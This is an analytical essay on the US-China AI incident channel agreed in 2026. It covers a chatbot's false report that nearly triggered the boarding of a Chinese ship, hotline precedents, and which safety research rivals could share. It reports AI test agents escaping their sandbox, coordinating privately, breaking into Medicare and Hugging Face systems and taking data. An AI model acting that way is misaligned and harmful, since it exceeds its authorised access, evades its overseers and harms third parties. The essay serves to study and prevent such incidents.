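On 18 September 2026, two days before Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York, CNN reported that a chatbot's mistake had nearly led American forces to board a Chinese cargo ship. If the boarding had gone ahead, Washington might have had to persuade Beijing that a software error had caused it.

### The Chinese cargo ship

CNN's original story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), dates the episode to spring 2026, during the American war with Iran. An analyst at Special Operations Command had intelligence related to the ship's manifest, or cargo list, and asked an AI chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered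 U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The report looked like any other, so its readers had no obvious reason to doubt it.

Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's article, in which all four anonymous sources described plans to intercept the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said military planes were already in the air. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called off the boarding. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese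 Ship*.

Neither government confirmed the story at the time. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not answer CNN's questions. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately reply to the news agency AFP, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said they knew nothing about it, according to Huxiu.

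CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying and did not say where it was going. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk (2026) points out that it is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. Some retellings add details missing from CNN's account. In Huxiu's version, the report said the ship was taking the parts to Iran, and a senior analyst spotted the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits an analyst at Special Operations Command with the discovery, whereas CNN credits only "officials". All these articles rely on the same four people, so their number does not make the story more certain.

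One source told CNN that the false report "almost started a war", which may be an overstatement. In November 2025 an American special operations team boarded a ship off Sri Lanka, seized military-related cargo believed to be going from China to Iran, and let the ship go, according to TRT World (2025). The raid stayed secret for weeks and no war followed. But Beijing would have found it harder to overlook an armed boarding in wartime that turned up no nuclear parts. China's foreign ministry was already complaining that spring of "malicious association and speculation" about another seized ship, the Touska, according to Space War. Trump had also announced that Xi had promised not to send weapons to Iran, so American officials could have read the false report as proof that Xi had broken his promise.

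An analyst chose to trust the chatbot and commanders chose to act on the report, so the boarding would have satisfied the understanding Trump and Xi reached in November that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. People also caught the mistake, which is a good argument for that understanding, but they caught it late because they did not know that a chatbot had supplied the central claim. An incident channel would not have helped, because the Americans could not warn China about an AI error before they noticed it, and once they noticed it they cancelled the operation.

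CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the American military has no joint rules for catching AI mistakes in identifying targets. The Pentagon's principles require military AI to be traceable and reliable, but different parts of the military use different tools and safety procedures. A January 2026 strategy aims to give all three million of the Pentagon's troops and civilian staff direct access to leading AI models, according to The Jerusalem Post. Officials justify the hurry partly by the danger of falling behind China. Fear of falling behind may therefore have made this kind of accident with a Chinese ship more likely.

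### When an AI agent breaks in by itself

Troops in the cargo ship case would have been acting on orders, but AI agents can enter another country's computers without being told to. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of the Australian government's Medicare statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. OpenAI disclosed the incident and said it had no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records.

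The intrusion at Hugging Face in July was larger. According to Huxiu, about 1,200 OpenAI test agents set up their own message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Around 700 escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and reached the internet. They attacked Hugging Face's servers and obtained private data. OpenAI later published a 37-page account of the incident.

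Australia is an American ally and Hugging Face is an American company, so neither had much reason to suspect an attack by the US government. If a Chinese company's test agents had instead broken into the American Medicare system, American investigators would have found hundreds of agents coordinating in private and taking data, as they might in a well-organised spying operation. The investigators would have remembered that US security agencies accuse Chinese AI companies of disguising their traffic, and that Chinese law requires companies to help the intelligence services. Even if the company had truthfully said that a test had gone wrong, few people in Washington would have believed it.

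OpenAI would have the same trouble in Beijing if its agents entered a Chinese hospital database. Chinese officials would point out that American AI companies work for the Pentagon and give security agencies early access to their models. A detailed report from OpenAI might help, but the officials could easily suspect that an American intelligence officer had edited it.

Xiao writes that when trust is low, a malfunction can look like a coordinated attack, and AI systems act so quickly that officials have less time to find out which it was. A government could also pass off a real attack as an accident. An intelligence service caught hacking a power company, for example, could blame a runaway AI agent. Because real agents have run away, the excuse would be plausible, and the victim could not settle the matter by asking.

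### A worked example

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, an AI agent from one country breaks into a hospital network in another. Before hearing anything from the first country, officials in the second think there is a 30% chance that the intrusion was deliberate. Out of 1,000 such intrusions, they would expect 300 attacks and 700 accidents.

The first government then sends a message saying that the intrusion was an accident. Suppose a government would send that message after 95% of real accidents, but also after 80% of deliberate attacks, since lying is easy. The 1,000 intrusions would produce 665 true messages and 240 false ones. Once a message arrives, the chance of an attack is therefore 240 out of 905, or about 27%. The message lowers the chance only slightly, from 30%, because a guilty government is almost as likely to send it as an innocent one.

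Technical logs, which record what the agent did and what instructions it had, are more useful. Suppose a government could supply convincing logs after 90% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, because detailed records are hard to fake. That gives 630 genuine sets of logs and 30 fake ones, so the chance of an attack falls to 30 out of 660, or about 5%. If the message and the logs are independent evidence, receiving both lowers it to about 4%.

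The same numbers show what happens if the victim asks for something and does not get it:

| What the victim learns | Chance that the intrusion was deliberate |
|---|---|
| Nothing so far | 30% |
| The other government says it was an accident | 27% |
| The other government stays silent | 63% |
| The other government supplies convincing logs | 5% |
| The other government supplies no convincing logs | 79% |

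Once a hotline exists and innocent governments normally use it, a government's silence raises suspicion much more than a message would reduce it. That suspicion could be unfair, since the government may not yet know that an agent has escaped. The company running the test might take days to notice, and longer to tell its government.

The result also depends heavily on how hard the logs are to fake. If a guilty government could produce convincing logs half the time, receiving them would lower the estimated chance of an attack only to about 19%. Innocent governments may also withhold logs to protect secrets. If they supplied logs after only 40% of accidents, a failure to supply them would raise the estimate to 39%, far below the 79% in the table, and it would be difficult to tell a guilty government from a secretive one.

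Distrust raises officials' initial estimate of the chance of an attack. If they start at 70%, they would still put it at 66% after the message and 21% after the logs. With patients' lives at risk, a one-in-five chance might be enough for them to prepare a counterattack. Good evidence can make up for a lot of distrust, but greater distrust requires better evidence.

### How earlier crisis lines worked

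EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche, in the magazine Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, uses the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. Xiao also recommends learning from the hotlines of that period.

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a direct line for typed messages. Its best-known success came on 8 June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. Moscow could have thought the Americans were joining the war. President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the planes were only going to investigate, and Kosygin passed this on to Egypt. Officials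 in Moscow read the message promptly, and Soviet ships in the area could check Johnson's claim by watching the planes.

Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have worked less well. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States said its intelligence officers had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The two presidents had shared a hotline for a year, but Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week. In June an American envoy went to Beijing with a detailed explanation, which the Chinese government rejected as unconvincing.

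The embassy bombing is the older crisis most like the cargo ship case, because in both, faulty intelligence led American forces towards a Chinese target. It also shows a weakness in the worked example. The Americans explained how the mistake had happened, but their explanation described the inner workings of their intelligence service, and China could check very little of it.

In April 2001 an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the Chinese island of Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot. The damaged EP-3 landed on Hainan without permission, and China held its crew of 24 for 11 days. Each government blamed the other's pilot, though they did not need to settle whether the collision was an act of war. China also objected to the spying flight itself, which the United States said had been in international airspace. China released the crew after the United States sent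 a letter saying it was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing.

Even when both sides accept that an incident was an accident, they can argue about whose fault it was. That gives a government a reason not to report an escaped AI agent. Reporting it means admitting that the agent came from its territory, and the other side may demand an apology, compensation or an inspection of the model. A rule that an early warning is not an admission of blame would make reporting easier, though the victim might still reasonably want compensation.

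In the balloon crisis of February 2023, China and the United States disagreed about intent from the start. China said that a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, had drifted off course over the United States. Washington called it a spy balloon and shot it down. Kimmel recounts that Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, a line set up for such crises, but that China's military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry said that the American decision to shoot it down had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

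Both governments may have been partly right about the balloon. Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, said that September that strong winds had probably blown it off its planned route, though he still considered it a surveillance balloon. An AI incident could also combine an accident with a deliberate operation. A military hacking agent sent against a foreign radar network might spread to a hospital by mistake, and its owner could truthfully call the spread an accident without disclosing the radar mission.

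Kimmel thinks that a hotline for AI incidents could go unused, as the military one did. China has often cut contact when relations were bad. It suspended several military and law-enforcement dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. American officials think talking is most necessary during a crisis, but from China's point of view, taking a call soon after a provocation can suggest that the provocation did not matter. If that is why calls go unanswered, better equipment will not solve the problem.

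### What a line for AI incidents would need

LaRoche argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for when an incident deserves a warning and a common understanding of how to respond to one. Without these, either side could mistake a technical event for an attack. Public statements about the channel agreed in September do not fill these gaps, and EconoTimes notes that they do not specify who would staff it.

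Staffing is probably the most urgent problem, given what happened in 1999 and 2023. The person on duty needs permission to acknowledge a warning and ask questions before the country's leaders have decided what they think. Using the line in quiet times would also help. Operators in Washington and Moscow sent each other test messages every hour, so they knew that the equipment worked and that a message did not in itself signal a crisis. American and Chinese officials could similarly exchange reports of minor AI incidents. A government that had regularly answered such reports would find it a little more awkward to ignore a new one, though it still could.

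But the two governments could not report every incident to each other. Huxiu cites a count by Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience of 1,664 incidents from February to early August 2026 in which AI systems escaped human control. There were 306 in July, about ten a day, and most did no real damage. If the governments reported all of these, the officials on duty might stop reading the reports carefully.

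A reporting threshold based on damage would leave out some of the most important cases. The cargo ship incident brought American troops close to boarding a Chinese ship, but it might not have qualified because it injured nobody and broke nothing. It would make more sense to base the threshold partly on whose systems or forces are involved. The governments could agree, for instance, to report any AI agent that enters the other country's hospitals, power grid or military networks, even if it does no harm. Companies would then have to tell their own governments quickly so that the governments could warn each other.

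Both governments would also have to agree on what counts as a reportable incident. Huxiu's commentator suspects that Beijing worries about Washington setting that threshold by itself, and compares such a threshold to a rope that the other side can pull whenever it likes. Washington would presumably dislike one set by Beijing just as much.

Evidence is the hardest part to arrange in advance, but the victim has its own record of the intrusion, including when the agent arrived, which files it opened and which commands it ran. If the victim keeps some of these details secret, it can check them against the logs the other government sends. An invented log would probably get something wrong. A match can show that the logs describe the right agent, but it cannot prove that nobody gave the agent a secret order, because a guilty government could send a genuine record of the agent's actions and alter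 only its instructions. Investigators would also need the original instructions, preferably from a system that prevents anyone from changing them later. The two countries would have to agree on such a system before an accident, when neither has anything to hide about it.

Some evidence would remain too secret to share. If American troops had boarded the cargo ship, the analyst's conversation with the chatbot would have been the best proof that the Americans had made an honest mistake. But the chatbot had drawn on classified signals intelligence, so showing China the full conversation could have revealed what the United States had intercepted and how.

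## The AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in 2026

The US and Chinese governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a line for AI incidents, but did not say publicly which incidents they would report on it or who would answer. The agreement took about four months to reach, after a two-year gap in official talks on AI risks.

### Why the talks resumed

When Trump returned to office, many people expected new US-China talks on AI safety. But Washington was lukewarm, and negotiations dealt mostly with chips and computing power, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The arrival of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that finds unknown software flaws, probably did the most to change this. In a CNBC interview at the time of the Beijing summit, Bessent described Mythos as a sudden jump in power and expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within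 months. He said the "two A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol to keep such models away from non-state actors.

Focusing on criminals and terrorists suits both governments. Each can threaten to retaliate if the other attacks its power grid, but such threats are much less effective against groups with no territory and no known location. This focus also lets both governments avoid discussing their own hacking.

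China was interested in talks before Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April, so the model explains the timing of the American change of mind better than it explains China's willingness to talk. According to aisafetychina, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for a revival of the official dialogue at Davos in January, and Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks in Munich in February. Mythos then gave Chinese advocates of cooperation a new argument. On the day Trump arrived in Beijing, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, cited the model in an essay on why the two countries should lead on AI governance.

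People on each side also said that the talks reflected their own country's strength. Bessent stressed that China was "substantially behind". Asia Times reported in July that Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai that month. That explanation doesn't fit the dates very well, since Trump and Xi had agreed to the talks two months before the conference. But both claims let a government talk to its rival without looking weak at home.

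### From Beijing to New York

China announced the dialogue first. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 19 May that the two presidents had agreed to start government talks on AI. The White House had not formally announced the talks by then, though Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed them in interviews. Bessent counted the planned talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements and thought they could begin within four to eight weeks.

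On 21 July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that US and Chinese officials would meet shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, for the first AI dialogue of the Trump administration. Four days before the meeting, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing "shared risks", according to *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026).

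Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed on a formal dialogue, including an emergency line for AI incidents, and wanted to start work on protocols. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026) reports that Bessent named two main kinds of risk: non-state actors and runaway AI agents.

Bessent's remarks in May were about misuse. He began discussing runaway agents after hundreds of OpenAI's test agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face. He blamed OpenAI's management for the attack rather than the agents, and said the laboratories had to answer for their own conduct and could slow down their research at any time. His position could make it easier for Washington to warn Beijing about an escaped agent, since the government would be reporting a company's failure and not its own. It could also discourage companies from reporting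 accidents, because they would be admitting fault.

Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). China's commerce ministry was more restrained. Its statement, as carried by Global Times, covers the AI discussion in one sentence, after a list of trade subjects such as tariff cuts and a planned investment council.

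### The two September texts compared

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the last evening, the White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The next day, China published its own list of results, which Xinhua carried in English as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The American wording below comes from the passage on AI quoted in IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

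| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Scope | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
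| Meaning of "incident" | No definition | No definition |

The sentences are so alike that the officials must have worked from a common draft. Both governments also wrote of the "next" exchange, so they counted the New York conversation as the first.

The most visible difference is the name. Trump has said that "super intelligence" is "much more accurate" because the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", so he seems to mean the same technology as before. But researchers have used "superintelligence" since long before 2026 for machines that far surpass people, and almost nobody would apply it to the chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot's mistake was an AI incident, but an American official who preferred not to report it could argue that it was not an "SI incident". A written definition would rule out that argument, though there is no sign that the US government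 chose the term to allow it.

Stan reports that before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats. Neither announcement includes that threshold. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) writes that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other.

China put AI seventh on its list of eight results. Below the list, it also promised that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". That memorandum could matter as much for AI accidents as the new channel. If a faulty Chinese drone hit an American ship, the American navy might call the Chinese military while officials in Beijing tried to explain through the AI channel. Neither government has said publicly which line it would use in such a case.

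The summit produced no major breakthrough, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, still saw the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make relations between the two countries stable for longer. On AI, the success of that attempt depends on whether officials do the detailed work after the summit.

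### What the Americans want to discuss

On 10 November Bessent described the American agenda to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", and that he said the dialogue should prevent a "misunderstanding between our two systems".

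EconoTimes points out that China's public summary of the dialogue does not list testing before release or human authority over AI. That is weak evidence of an objection, because the summary is only three sentences long. Some people who write for Chinese readers want to discuss these subjects. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Caixin, 2026), Gilad Abiri proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had suggested exchanging methods for evaluating models, provided the exchange was mutual. Cai wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into a risk assessment system defined by the United States alone. If other Chinese experts agree, the argument will be more about who designs the tests than about whether to test models.

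The Chinese ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same dinner as Bessent. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that he called for more cooperation in trade, science and technology and said the road ahead would have twists and turns. Two days later, an editorial in the state-run China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), was blunter. It supported the dialogue but said it was contradictory for Washington to promote AI cooperation while restricting high-tech exports to China.

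### Shenzhen and the missing session

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne quotes him describing it in two ways. He first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

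The second version is much narrower. A warship may have guns that detect and shoot down incoming drones automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. The first version would require the navy to include a person in that decision, while under the second it could leave the guns on automatic, since shooting down one drone is hardly a major operation. "Involved" is also a weaker word than the "control" over nuclear decisions that Biden and Xi had promised in Lima, because a clerk who merely forwards a computer's order is involved in it without controlling it.

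Bessent was paraphrasing on television, so his words are not a reliable guide to what the presidents agreed. A Chinese account of the conversation would be the best check on them. The exact wording matters here because American and Chinese experts define human control of weapons differently, as the Brookings-Tsinghua glossaries showed.

In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua had recommended bringing Britain, France, Russia and the United Nations into the nuclear promise and working out detailed procedures for keeping it. In Bessent's description, the understanding between Trump and Xi instead extended the principle from nuclear weapons to other military action.

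It is unclear whether the AI dialogue session due in November took place. In September, Bessent expected senior officials to meet in Shenzhen about two months later to discuss AI risks and the incident line, and in his November speech he linked the dialogue to the leaders' meeting there. On 17 November, EconoTimes noted that the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue. A picture caption in Caixin on 24 November still described the next dialogue as due that month, but an editor may have copied the wording from September.

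The presidents' conversation may have counted as the session, because both governments had promised only an "exchange" without saying who had to attend. But the presidents are unlikely to have settled which incidents require a warning or how quickly a duty officer must send one.

### Guardrails and the United Nations

In May, Trump told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to put on guardrails while the United States and China were competing, but he also said he wanted some. In September he agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

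Under the incident channel, a company can train as powerful a model as it likes, provided that its government sends a warning when something goes wrong. The lack of restrictions made the channel easy for Trump to accept, but it also means the channel can only limit the damage from an accident, not prevent one.

Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, set another limit. Stan quotes him warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejecting "a globalist scheme of control". China wants almost the opposite. On 28 September a foreign reporter noted that China had long favoured broad multilateral work on AI, including ethical rules, and asked Guo whether its position was changing, since the new arrangement looked more like the narrow American approach of safety talks and warnings. Guo replied that China had always wanted the UN to be the main channel for governing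 AI, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026) reports that he also said China was willing to keep talking to the United States, and called such talks part of building a stable relationship between the two countries.

China can hold both positions as long as the two governments only warn each other of accidents, which doesn't require the UN's permission. The positions become harder to combine if the dialogue starts to produce standards. If the two governments agreed on a test for dangerous hacking ability, developers in other countries would come under pressure to pass it, and their governments could fairly complain that two powers had written the rules without them. China often makes that complaint itself. On 16 November another foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, was asked about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other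 countries, and said that nobody should form "closed and exclusive" circles in this field (Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026)).

Chinese commentators also describe a longer agenda than the American one. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) mentions false information, privacy and algorithmic discrimination as well as malicious use, and suggests that the two countries do research for the public good and help build global rules. These are all real problems, but if officials meet only every two months or so, each new subject leaves less time for the incident channel.

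### What an alert would have to contain

The most detailed Chinese list of open questions comes from Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to the state broadcaster that had warned that safety talks could become a way to contain China. By the time of Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it was more hopeful and described a "policy window" as open. A person connected with the Chinese negotiators had explained that time was very short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specific problems in November. The article then proposes that they:

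- agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control;
- settle which incidents to report, how soon, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report;
- place AI within wider exchanges between the two countries, give China a full part in the discussion and let more countries be heard.

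It is unclear how much of this came from the negotiator and how much from the commentator. Kratsios has more or less ruled out any path from the third proposal to global rules. The first two proposals are closer to what Bessent wants, and the emphasis on models that escape or get out of control is encouraging for anyone worried about accidents. Bessent and a Chinese state media account had both put runaway AI on the agenda.

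According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each government to be able to report a serious incident involving "its" models. That works for a company's own test agents, because the company runs them and can see what they do, but it works badly for open-weight models. If a gang in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to shut down a hospital in Ohio, the Americans would find out first, and perhaps nobody in China would know about the attack. The channel would therefore have to carry questions from victims as well as warnings from the country where a model was made.

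Bessent said in May that the American companies' cooperation with the government on safety had been entirely voluntary. If it stays voluntary, Washington cannot guarantee that it will learn of the incidents it might promise to tell Beijing about. Jerry McNerney, a state senator in California, where several of the largest AI companies are based, told Yuyuan Tantian that the state could try out cooperation before the federal government does. California has relevant experience, since its 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. But a state cannot conduct foreign policy for the country, so someone in Washington would still have to pass any warning on to Beijing.

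The California law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 gave operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report serious cybersecurity incidents. A report that arrives after 15 days would be useless for stopping an AI agent that is moving through a foreign hospital network. But one hour may be too short to find out what happened, and a rushed explanation that turns out to be wrong could look like a lie.

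The governments could deal with this by sending a warning first and an explanation later. The warning might say only that an agent has escaped, which networks it may have reached and how to block it. The cause and the technical records could follow over the next few days. The United States and China already accept a similar arrangement for nuclear accidents. A convention negotiated in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster, requires a government to notify others immediately of an accident that may spread significant radiation across a border, then supply further details as it gets them. Each member also names a contact point that is available at all times.

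The nuclear convention is easier to apply, because other countries can measure radiation and usually trace its source. A government that hides a reactor accident will probably be caught, as the Soviet Union was when a Swedish power station detected the fallout. The origin of an AI agent is easier to disguise. Yuyuan Tantian's question about penalties is therefore hard to answer, because a government that kept silent could say it didn't know about the agent, and the other side often couldn't disprove it.

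The first warning needs very little proof, because a hospital, for example, can block a suspicious agent without deciding whether somebody sent it on purpose. Evidence such as tamper-proof logs becomes important only when the victim considers retaliating.

### Who could answer the line

No government office was created for this work, and each of the obvious candidates lacks something. On the American side:

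- **The Treasury** leads the talks and can reach He Lifeng, but it does not evaluate AI models.
- **The State Department** has diplomats and helped to lead the 2024 talks, but would need other agencies to explain a technical warning.
- **CAISI** can test models. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. It has no authority to negotiate with China, and its parent, the Commerce Department, runs the trade blacklist.
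- **CISA**, the cybersecurity agency, helps to defend American infrastructure and could probably make sense of an intrusion fastest. It also signed the September advisory on distillation.

China has a similar problem:

- **The commerce ministry** runs the trade consultations in which the first conversation on AI took place, but AI safety is outside its usual work.
- **The foreign ministry** led in Geneva and has since spoken publicly for the dialogue, but it relies on outsiders for technical advice.
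- **The Cyberspace Administration of China** regulates AI services and sent officials to Geneva in 2024. Unlike CAISI, it can keep a chatbot off the market, but its checks have concentrated on forbidden content, and it is also the country's internet censor.
- **The China AI Safety and Development Association** has the technical experts, but it cannot give orders to a ministry or make promises for one.

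These lists help illustrate Asia Society's argument about an "expertise-authority gap". If a Chinese warning about an escaped agent reached the Treasury on a Sunday, the officer on duty would need CISA to look for the agent, CAISI to judge whether the model could have done what the message describes, and the State Department or the White House to approve a reply. If those offices had never practised together, Beijing might wait hours for that reply.

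The gap may be less serious for a warning line than for the rest of the dialogue, because one office doesn't have to do everything. Each government could put a diplomat and a technical specialist on duty together, with a list of people to call at any hour. That would be much cheaper than a new agency. This arrangement would not be enough for agreeing on common tests or thresholds, because the negotiators themselves need to understand the models and have the power to commit their governments.

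It is also uncertain which Chinese ministry will be in charge. On 24 September the commerce ministry placed the AI talks under the trade consultations. In the list of results two days later, the AI dialogue was a separate item from trade, and on the 28th the foreign ministry answered questions about it. A separate dialogue could bring in more specialists, but the trade negotiators meet often and have their leaders' attention, which the officials who went to Geneva in 2024 soon lost.

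Leaving AI with the trade negotiators is risky. At the Washington summit the two presidents extended their tariff truce by only two months, and its future will probably depend on their meeting in Miami in mid-December. If the truce ends, Bessent and He will have to manage a new trade war and the AI incident line at the same time.

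## Which safety research rivals can share

American and Chinese officials would find it easier to use an incident channel if their researchers could already share safety research on how AI systems fail. But each government has reasons to withhold this research, which can strengthen a rival's models or reveal where AI systems are vulnerable to attack.

### How safety research can help a rival

The usual example of safety research that also makes models more useful is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to explain how to build a bomb, but also much better at following instructions, which is useful to an army or a company. Guest and Williams point out that sharing such a technique with a rival reduces accidents but also helps the rival build more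 useful systems of every kind, including offensive ones.

Some benefits of research are hard to foresee. Researchers who study how models work internally, partly to learn whether people can trust them, seem to have helped others build models that read longer texts. An official checking that research for military value would probably have found none.

Talking about failures can also expose weaknesses. An engineer who explains how AI systems in American power stations fail is telling the audience how to cause those failures. Guest and Williams also ask whether such disclosures make countries race harder, but find no clear answer. A government that had overestimated its rival might relax on learning the truth, while one that found itself slightly behind might cut its safety tests to catch up.

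They consider some technical subjects safer to share, including ways to detect unusual behaviour in an AI system, stop it from seeking too much influence and keep several systems safe when they interact. All three could help prevent AI accidents and should add little to what a model can do.

### Four risks and four areas of research

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, sorted these worries into four risks. Joint research could:

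- advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere;
- help the rival more than oneself, and so narrow a lead;
- expose other secrets, such as the layout of a water system that researchers study to estimate how badly AI could damage it;
- give the rival an opening to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that the two sides write together.

They then judged how far each risk applies to four areas of research. Verification means methods for checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. Protocols are written procedures and best practices. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research, and evaluations test what a model can do and how safe it is.

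| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

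Protocols score best because they mostly record what both sides already know. The remaining danger is political, since a country can push for standards that favour its own companies.

Verification comes second. It usually confirms what the owner of a system has already said, so the checker learns little about how to build a better one. But an inspector in a data centre may learn how its guards and locks work, and a partner who helps write the checking software could hide a flaw in it and use that to cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the software and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

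Infrastructure scores worst because computers bought for safety research can train any kind of model. But sharing them gives each side a better chance of noticing what the other is doing.

The scores are the group's judgements, and they don't account for the benefits of each area, so a low-risk area could also be fairly useless. The areas are also broad. Evaluations, for example, include both tests for biased answers and the far more sensitive tests for hacking ability. None of the 22 authors listed a Chinese institution, and an expert in Beijing who worries about American spies might rate the risk of a data centre inspection much higher than "minimal to moderate".

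### An incident form and a hacking test

One safer project is a common form for reporting AI incidents. Bucknall and colleagues include incident standards among the protocols that countries could develop together. American and Chinese experts would use the form to settle questions that the September announcements left open, such as what counts as an incident and who receives which details.

Work on the reporting form doesn't require anyone to open a model or explain how they trained it, so it advances nobody's AI. The blank form contains no secrets, and although a completed one might reveal which hospital software had a security flaw, the experts could agree to leave that out until somebody has fixed it. There is also little room for harm, though either side could push for a definition that suits it. For example, excluding models that people had downloaded would spare China many awkward reports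 about its open-weight models.

A joint test of whether a model can black out a city is much riskier. The testers first need a realistic copy of the software that controls a power grid. Engineers who know the real grid's weak points will want to include them in the copy, which will reveal them to the other country's engineers.

Testers have to get a model to do its best, or they may wrongly conclude that it is harmless. Some of their methods are also useful outside testing. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their reasoning models. A tester who shows a foreign colleague a similar method may also help improve that colleague's models.

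Somebody also has to run the model, and visitors with privileged access might copy or tamper with it. Once the test exists, anyone trying to build a better hacking model can use the score to measure their progress.

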